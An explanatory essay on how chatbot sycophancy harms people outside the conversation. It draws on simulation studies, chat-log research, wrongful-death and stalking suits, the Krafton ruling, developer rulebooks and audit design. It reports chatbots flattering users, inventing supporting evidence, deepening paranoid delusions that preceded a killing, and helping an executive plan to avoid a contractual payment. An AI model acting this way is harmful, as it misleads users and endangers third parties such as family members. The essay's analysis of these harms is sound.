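An assistant that agrees too readily can harm people who never use it. A user may pass on a false belief that the assistant strengthened, or may act on that belief and hurt someone. Researchers have studied how such beliefs spread mainly through simulations. Most of what is known about users who act on them and hurt others comes from lawsuits.

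### How agreement can mislead a careful user

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulated conversations between a chatbot and a user who reasons perfectly from what she is told. She wants to know whether a claim is true, for example that vaccines are safe, and starts out at 50%. Each round has four steps:

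1. The user states an opinion. If she is 70% sure that vaccines are safe, she says so 70% of the time and says the opposite 30% of the time.
2. The chatbot sees two pieces of evidence, such as the day's headlines. Each has a 60% chance of supporting the truth.
3. The chatbot reports one of them. An impartial reply picks one at random and reports it accurately. A flattering reply gives whichever report would most strengthen the opinion she has just stated, even if the chatbot has to invent it.
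4. The user updates her belief as if the reply were impartial.

A report is 1.5 times as likely (0.6/0.4) if the view it supports is true than if it is false, so it multiplies the odds of that view by 1.5. One report takes the user from 50% to 60%, two in the same direction to 69%, and five to 88%. Once she has heard 12 more reports for a view than against it, she is over 99% sure. The surer she becomes, the more often she states the same opinion and the more often a flattering reply confirms it, even though the chatbot isn't trying to convince her of anything in particular.

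Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations of up to 100 rounds at each rate of flattery, and counted how often the user became 99% sure of something false. This almost never happened with an impartial chatbot, but it happened half the time with one that always flattered, because the user's first opinion was as likely to be wrong as right. Even a chatbot that flattered in 10% of its replies caused this measurably more often than an impartial one.

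Banning invented evidence helps, but a chatbot can still choose which of two true headlines to mention. If the user states the false view, at least one headline supports it 64% of the time, while a randomly chosen one would support it only 40%. So a user convinced of something false hears more evidence for her mistake than against it once about 42% of the replies are flattering, or 17% if the chatbot can invent evidence.

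The researchers also simulated a wary user, who knows that the chatbot may flatter her and estimates how often from its replies. She was much less likely to become deluded, but when the chatbot flattered her 10% to 50% of the time, she still became deluded more often than with an impartial chatbot. At higher rates the flattery was so obvious that she stopped learning from the chatbot, and her confidence in the belief stayed near 50%.

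Real users may not be this alert. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) gave novices problem-solving tasks with a more or a less sycophantic chatbot, and most did not notice the difference. Some blamed themselves, for instance for not asking the flattering chatbot for other ideas. One participant rated the less sycophantic chatbot as unreliable because it had contradicted their mistaken theory. Even users who suspect flattery may not be protected. Chandra and colleagues mention two men, Eugene Torres and Allan Brooks, who came to suspect that their chatbots were flattering them but still became more deluded.

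### Passing the belief on

*The Sycophancy Externality* (Konigsberg, 2026) adds a listener to this simulation. After 50 rounds with the chatbot, the user talks to a friend for ten rounds. The friend also starts at 50%, assumes the user is an ordinary honest source, and updates her belief on everything she hears. Konigsberg calls the result "contagion" and measures it by how much less the friend believes the truth, on average, than she would have if the user had talked to an impartial chatbot.

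| Share of replies that flatter | Friend of a trusting user | Friend of a wary user | Wary user's effect as a share of the trusting user's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | −3.9 points | −3.6 points | 91% |
| 80% | −9.8 points | −9.4 points | 97% |
| 100% | −11.4 points | −9.8 points | 86% |

When a chatbot flattered users in 80% of its replies, 44.5% of trusting users became deluded, compared with fewer than 0.2% of wary ones. But Konigsberg estimates that wary users harmed their friends 85% to 95% as much as trusting users did, and concludes that vigilance protects the user but hardly anyone she talks to. His explanation is that a deluded user sounds odd, so her friends discount what she says, while a wary user sounds reasonable and passes on a slight bias that nobody notices.

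The simulation doesn't contain that mechanism. The simulated friend never discounts anyone, however odd they sound, so detection can't explain the results.

The results have more to do with how Konigsberg measures contagion. With the model's settings, an impartial chatbot would leave the user about 89% sure of the truth on average, and her friend about 62% sure. If the user had never opened a chatbot and had stayed at 50%, her friend would also stay at 50% on average, 12 points below the 62% benchmark. Konigsberg's measure would count this gap as contagion, as large as any in the table, even though no chatbot had flattered the user.

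At high rates of flattery, the wary user therefore mostly leaves her friend uninformed rather than misled. She has learned to ignore her chatbot, so she knows little, and her friend misses out on what an impartial chatbot would have taught them both. At the 40% rate, the friend still ends up about 58% sure of the truth, which is better than if neither of them had used a chatbot.

### Reports that aren't fresh evidence

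The friend in the model treats each of the user's ten remarks as new evidence. But the user makes up each observation according to what her beliefs lead her to expect, rather than repeating headlines or saying how sure she is. If she is certain of the false view, 60% of her remarks support it. If she is undecided, her remarks are as random as ten coin tosses, and about one time in 18 they leave the friend more than 90% sure of the false view.

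Suppose instead that the friend asked the user how sure she was. A wary user who had learned to ignore a very flattering chatbot would say "about fifty-fifty", which would give the friend no reason to change her own mind, so the user's wariness would protect them both. A deluded user would say she was 99% sure, and a friend who believed her would be misled.

The averages also understate how much the wary user protects friends, even in Konigsberg's version. If the chatbot always flatters, half of the trusting users become convinced of the truth and half of the opposite, so their effects on their friends cancel out on average. But about 9% of those friends end up more than 90% sure of something false, compared with 5.5% of the friends of someone who stays undecided. If people do harm mainly when they are very sure of something false, that difference matters more than the average.

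Konigsberg says his model doesn't measure contagion among real people, and he expects a more suspicious friend to reduce the effect without removing it. His assumption of a less suspicious friend has some basis, since people repeat claims without saying where they came from, and hearing something ten times can feel like having ten reasons to believe it. But the claim that wary users are nearly as contagious as trusting ones depends on this assumption and on the choice of benchmark.

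He also found that when the chatbot always flattered but could report only true evidence, the friend of a trusting user lost 1.6 points instead of 11.4. When the user was also wary, the simulation showed no detectable loss. Making the chatbot more accurate helps every friend the user talks to, including those who don't know she uses one.

Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment partly tests these simulations. Their mildly flattering chatbot moderated people's choices, which fits the simulated result that a moderately flattering source can be better than none. But nobody in the study then talked to a friend, so the experiment can't show how much of that benefit people pass on.

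### What the chat logs show

The best evidence about severe cases comes from users' own chat logs. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) studied conversations from 19 people who reported psychological harm. According to Konigsberg's summary, the logs contained 391,562 messages, and more than 80% of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy. In 37.5% of their messages, the chatbots attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas. One called a user's idea the kind of thing that becomes "multibillion-dollar IP".

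Some of the harm reached other people. Konigsberg reports that the cases included broken family relationships and users who told the chatbot they intended to hurt someone. One man attempted violence against employees of an AI company because he believed, with the chatbot's encouragement, that the company had killed his AI girlfriend.

These 19 people came to the researchers' attention because something had gone wrong, so their logs can't show how common such harm is. They also can't show what would have happened without the chatbot. Someone who is becoming delusional may seek out agreement. The chatbot's agreement may make the delusion worse, or the logs may only record it.

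### Two suits over the same killing

Stein-Erik Soelberg talked to GPT-4o for months and believed that people close to him were spying on him and trying to kill him. He then killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, before killing himself. Her estate is suing OpenAI over her death and his estate is suing over his, and both blame the company for strengthening that belief.

| | Suit for Soelberg's estate | Suit for Adams's estate |
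|---|---|---|
| Brought by | Emily Lyons, the estate's administrator | First County Bank, the estate's executor |
| Court | Federal court in San Francisco | San Francisco Superior Court |
| Did the dead person use ChatGPT? | Yes | No |
| Main question | Did ChatGPT contribute to his suicide? | Did ChatGPT contribute to his killing her? |
| Ruling in early 2026 | The case need not wait for the state suit | The court grouped the case with 11 others and paused them all |

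According to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026), the plaintiffs in both suits claim that ChatGPT was defectively designed and that OpenAI failed to warn of its dangers. Soelberg's estate says that the chatbot's tendency to agree, combined with its memory of earlier conversations, deepened his psychosis. The bank says in its complaint, quoted in Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*, that ChatGPT "eagerly accepted every seed of Stein-Erik's delusional thinking". The rulings so far have not tested these allegations.

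OpenAI argued that the state case should go first because the federal suit would repeat it and waste the courts' resources (Mealey's, *OpenAI Says State Action Should Take Lead In ChatGPT Murder-Suicide Case*, 2026). Under the Colorado River doctrine, named after a 1976 Supreme Court case, a federal judge may set a case aside for a similar one in state court, but only in exceptional circumstances.

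On 13 April 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg refused, because he had "substantial doubt" that the state case would settle the federal one. Besides the difference between harm to others and self-harm, he cited the claim that OpenAI failed to warn, which depends on which risks OpenAI knew or should have known about. A jury could decide that OpenAI had good reason to expect some users to harm themselves but not to expect one to attack his mother. Adams's estate would then lose that claim, and the verdict would do little to settle her son's.

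In February, San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) paused 12 California suits until a judge is assigned to manage them together. OpenAI supported the grouping, and First County Bank opposed it. The lawyers who proposed it said their eight original cases involved consumers injured or killed through using ChatGPT. Adams's case, which joined later, doesn't fit that description. The lawyers also blamed several features, including ChatGPT's memory, human-like manner and constant availability, so a verdict against OpenAI would not necessarily single out ChatGPT's agreeableness.

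As of June 2026, Law360's list of coverage of the federal suit, *Emily Lyons v. OpenAi Foundation et al*, included nothing newer than the April ruling. Late in the year, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* described the families in the state cases as still learning whether the law can hold the company responsible.

### A woman who feared her former partner

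In another suit, the person outside the conversation was still alive and asked the court to prevent harm. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* reports that a woman sued OpenAI anonymously in April 2026. She said she was in immediate danger from a former boyfriend, recently released from a mental health facility, who would use ChatGPT again to plan threats and violence.

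OpenAI said it had suspended the man's account on 8 April, when it first learned of the situation. The woman sued the next day. Her lawyer accused the company of refusing to act for months. The judge kept the account blocked and ordered OpenAI to give her lawyers the man's chat logs by 17 April. An early order like this protects someone while a case goes on, but it doesn't establish that ChatGPT encouraged the man or that OpenAI is liable.

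The logs matter because an outsider can rarely see what a chatbot said about her. Adams's estate could quote Soelberg's conversations because they had been posted on social media. Without such posts, a victim's family might never learn that a chatbot was involved and so have no reason to ask a court for the records.

### An executive who wanted to avoid a payment

The Delaware case *Fortis Advisors v. Krafton* got further than the California suits, because the judge made findings after a trial. Krafton, a South Korean games company, had bought the American studio Unknown Worlds for $500 million and promised up to $250 million more if the studio's sales were high enough. When that payment began to look likely, Krafton's chief executive asked ChatGPT how to avoid it, despite warnings from inside the company about the legal risk. Krafton then removed the studio's leaders. In March 2026 the Court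 of Chancery ruled that this broke the contract and ordered Krafton to reinstate the studio's chief executive.

ChatGPT first told the executive that the payment would be hard to cancel, rather than flattering him, and helped him plan a way around it only when he continued. The case is better evidence that an assistant will help a determined user act against other people than that ChatGPT talked the executive into it.

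Unlike Adams, the outsiders here had a contract with the user's company, which could afford to pay, and a trial that brought the conversations to light. They could recover their loss from the person who took the advice without showing that OpenAI had done anything wrong. This gives other executives a reason to distrust a chatbot's clever plan, since they may have to pay for the harm it does.

### Liability to people who never used the product

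When the user is dead, poor or mentally ill, suing him achieves little, and the developer is the only party left that could have prevented the harm. California has allowed bystanders to sue the makers of defective products since *Elmore v. American Motors* (1969). The state's Supreme Court reasoned that bystanders, unlike buyers, cannot inspect a product or choose a reputable maker. A person likewise cannot inspect the chatbot that a son or former partner uses, or choose its maker.

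Liability to users alone would give developers too little reason to be careful. In an invented example, a safeguard costs a developer $5 million a year and prevents $3 million in harm to users and $4 million in harm to other people. The safeguard saves the developer at most $3 million if only users can sue, which is less than it costs, but up to $7 million if outsiders can sue too. This is one reason it matters that courts consider Adams's death separately from her son's.

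An outsider who sues must still persuade a court that a conversation can be a defective product. The outsider must then show that the design caused the harm, even though the user chose to act and may have been ill before using ChatGPT. A failure to warn is also harder for a bystander to prove, because a warning on the screen might have reached Soelberg but Adams would not have seen it.

Some plaintiffs compare the chatbot to a therapist. Soelberg's estate accuses OpenAI of practising psychology without a licence. Since *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), a therapist in California whose patient threatens an identifiable person may have a duty to protect that person. The same duty would be difficult to apply to a chatbot because it has so many users. Suppose one in 100,000 of a billion users is a serious danger to someone, and a detection system catches all of them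 but also wrongly flags one user in 1,000. It would flag 10,000 dangerous people and about a million harmless ones. Calling the police on everyone flagged would also cause harm. Suspending the account or having a person read the conversation would be a more proportionate response to most flags.

Even generous liability rules would not cover most small harms. Cheng and colleagues found that flattery made people less willing to make amends after a quarrel, but nobody will sue OpenAI because a friend didn't apologise. If a million people each lose $20 because someone they know took flattering advice, they lose $20 million in total, but probably none of them will sue. Public officials can act on harms that are too small or scattered for private suits. Konigsberg mentions that 42 state attorneys general wrote to AI companies in December 2025 to demand safeguards against sycophantic and delusional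 replies.

### Written rules about other people

Developers can also tell their models to take outsiders into account. OpenAI publishes its rules as the Model Spec, and Anthropic publishes a constitution for Claude.

The Model Spec ranks instructions by authority. Users can change some of the assistant's default behaviour, but they can't override the Spec's highest rules. It tells the assistant not to be sycophantic, and says that an assistant can do harm by following instructions, for example by helping a user commit violence. Anthropic's constitution lists harm to third parties among the costs that Claude should weigh. It also distinguishes the people Claude works for from others affected by the work. In a negotiation, for instance, Claude should represent its own side but be honest and considerate towards the other.

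These rules affect the model only if training makes it follow them. Developers can reward replies that follow the rules, as OpenAI does. In Anthropic's constitutional AI method, a model criticises and rewrites its own replies according to written principles, and an AI judge then uses such principles to choose between replies. In deliberative alignment, OpenAI trains a model on the text of its safety rules so that the model can recall the relevant ones and reason about them before it answers. Either method can train a model to take into account a loss to someone who never rates its replies, such as the user's flatmate.

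The company decides how much weight to give these protections. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* reports that the parents of Bowen Wan, an engineer with epilepsy, sued in October 2026, saying GPT-4o gave her a 25-day plan for stopping her medication. Their complaint criticises OpenAI for making refusal to reproduce copyrighted text a firm rule in its Model Spec while giving its guidance on regulated medical advice less authority. OpenAI called her death "incredibly heartbreaking" and said it has since discontinued the model. It had not yet answered the complaint in court.

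Wan was a user, not an outsider, but the comparison with copyright suggests why some outsiders are better protected than others. Copyright owners are outsiders too, yet they can find copied text, prove that it is theirs and sue. Another, more innocent explanation is that it is easier to tell a model not to reproduce a song than to decide which medical questions it should refuse, and a ban on all medication advice would deprive many people of useful answers.

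Quarrels are harder to write rules for than explicit threats. An assistant can recognise the danger when a user says he wants to hurt his mother, even if it knows nothing else about her. But if he says she is spying on him, it has only his word for it. Rules can require the assistant to mention other explanations and not to confirm what it can't know, but it still won't have the mother's account.

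### Outside audits

A company that writes the rules for its model and also judges whether the model follows them has the same conflict of interest as a factory that measures its own pollution. Outside auditors could check whether the model follows the rules. Illinois will require audits of some AI developers from 2028.

The value of such an audit depends on who chooses and pays the auditor. If the developer does both, an auditor who reports too many faults may lose a client, and that client may be one of only a few large AI companies. An audit firm with 15 equally large clients risks about 7% of its income by annoying one of them, while a firm with three risks a third. Customers who mostly care about harm to themselves give the developer little reason to hire a strict auditor.

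A state could assign the auditors and have a second team repeat some of their tests, as in the Gujarat reform. Repeating tests on a chatbot is cheaper than measuring a factory's smoke again, because the second team can send the same questions to the same model. Developers would have to keep the audited version available. They also couldn't know the questions in advance, because they could then train the model to pass. Independent auditors would be harder to find, though, because the industry is small and many people with the necessary skills have worked for the developers or hope to.

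The audit also has to test for harm to people outside the conversation. California's and New York's laws on frontier AI mainly address catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons. An audit limited to those risks could pass a model that tells users their mothers are plotting against them. An audit that checks only whether a developer followed its own rules could also pass that model, if the rules barely cover harm to outsiders.

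Auditors could test for flattery without knowing who is right in a quarrel. They could describe each quarrel to the assistant in two separate conversations, once from each person's side. If the assistant sides with the speaker in 80% of the conversations from each side, it has told both people they were right in at least 60% of the quarrels. This test would detect a bias against the absent person even if every user was happy with the reply.

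Delusions that build up over months are harder to test for. Auditors would need to simulate many long conversations. If a dangerous failure happens in one conversation in 1,000, they would have to run about 3,000 to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Real chat logs would be more informative, but they contain private details about users and the people they discuss, so auditors would need strict limits on what they could read and keep.

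An annual audit could easily have missed the overly flattering GPT-4o update, which OpenAI withdrew within days. Auditors would have to test each major update before its release, and someone would need the power to delay it if the tests went badly. Without that power, a company could read an honest report and launch anyway, as OpenAI did in 2025 despite its expert testers' doubts.
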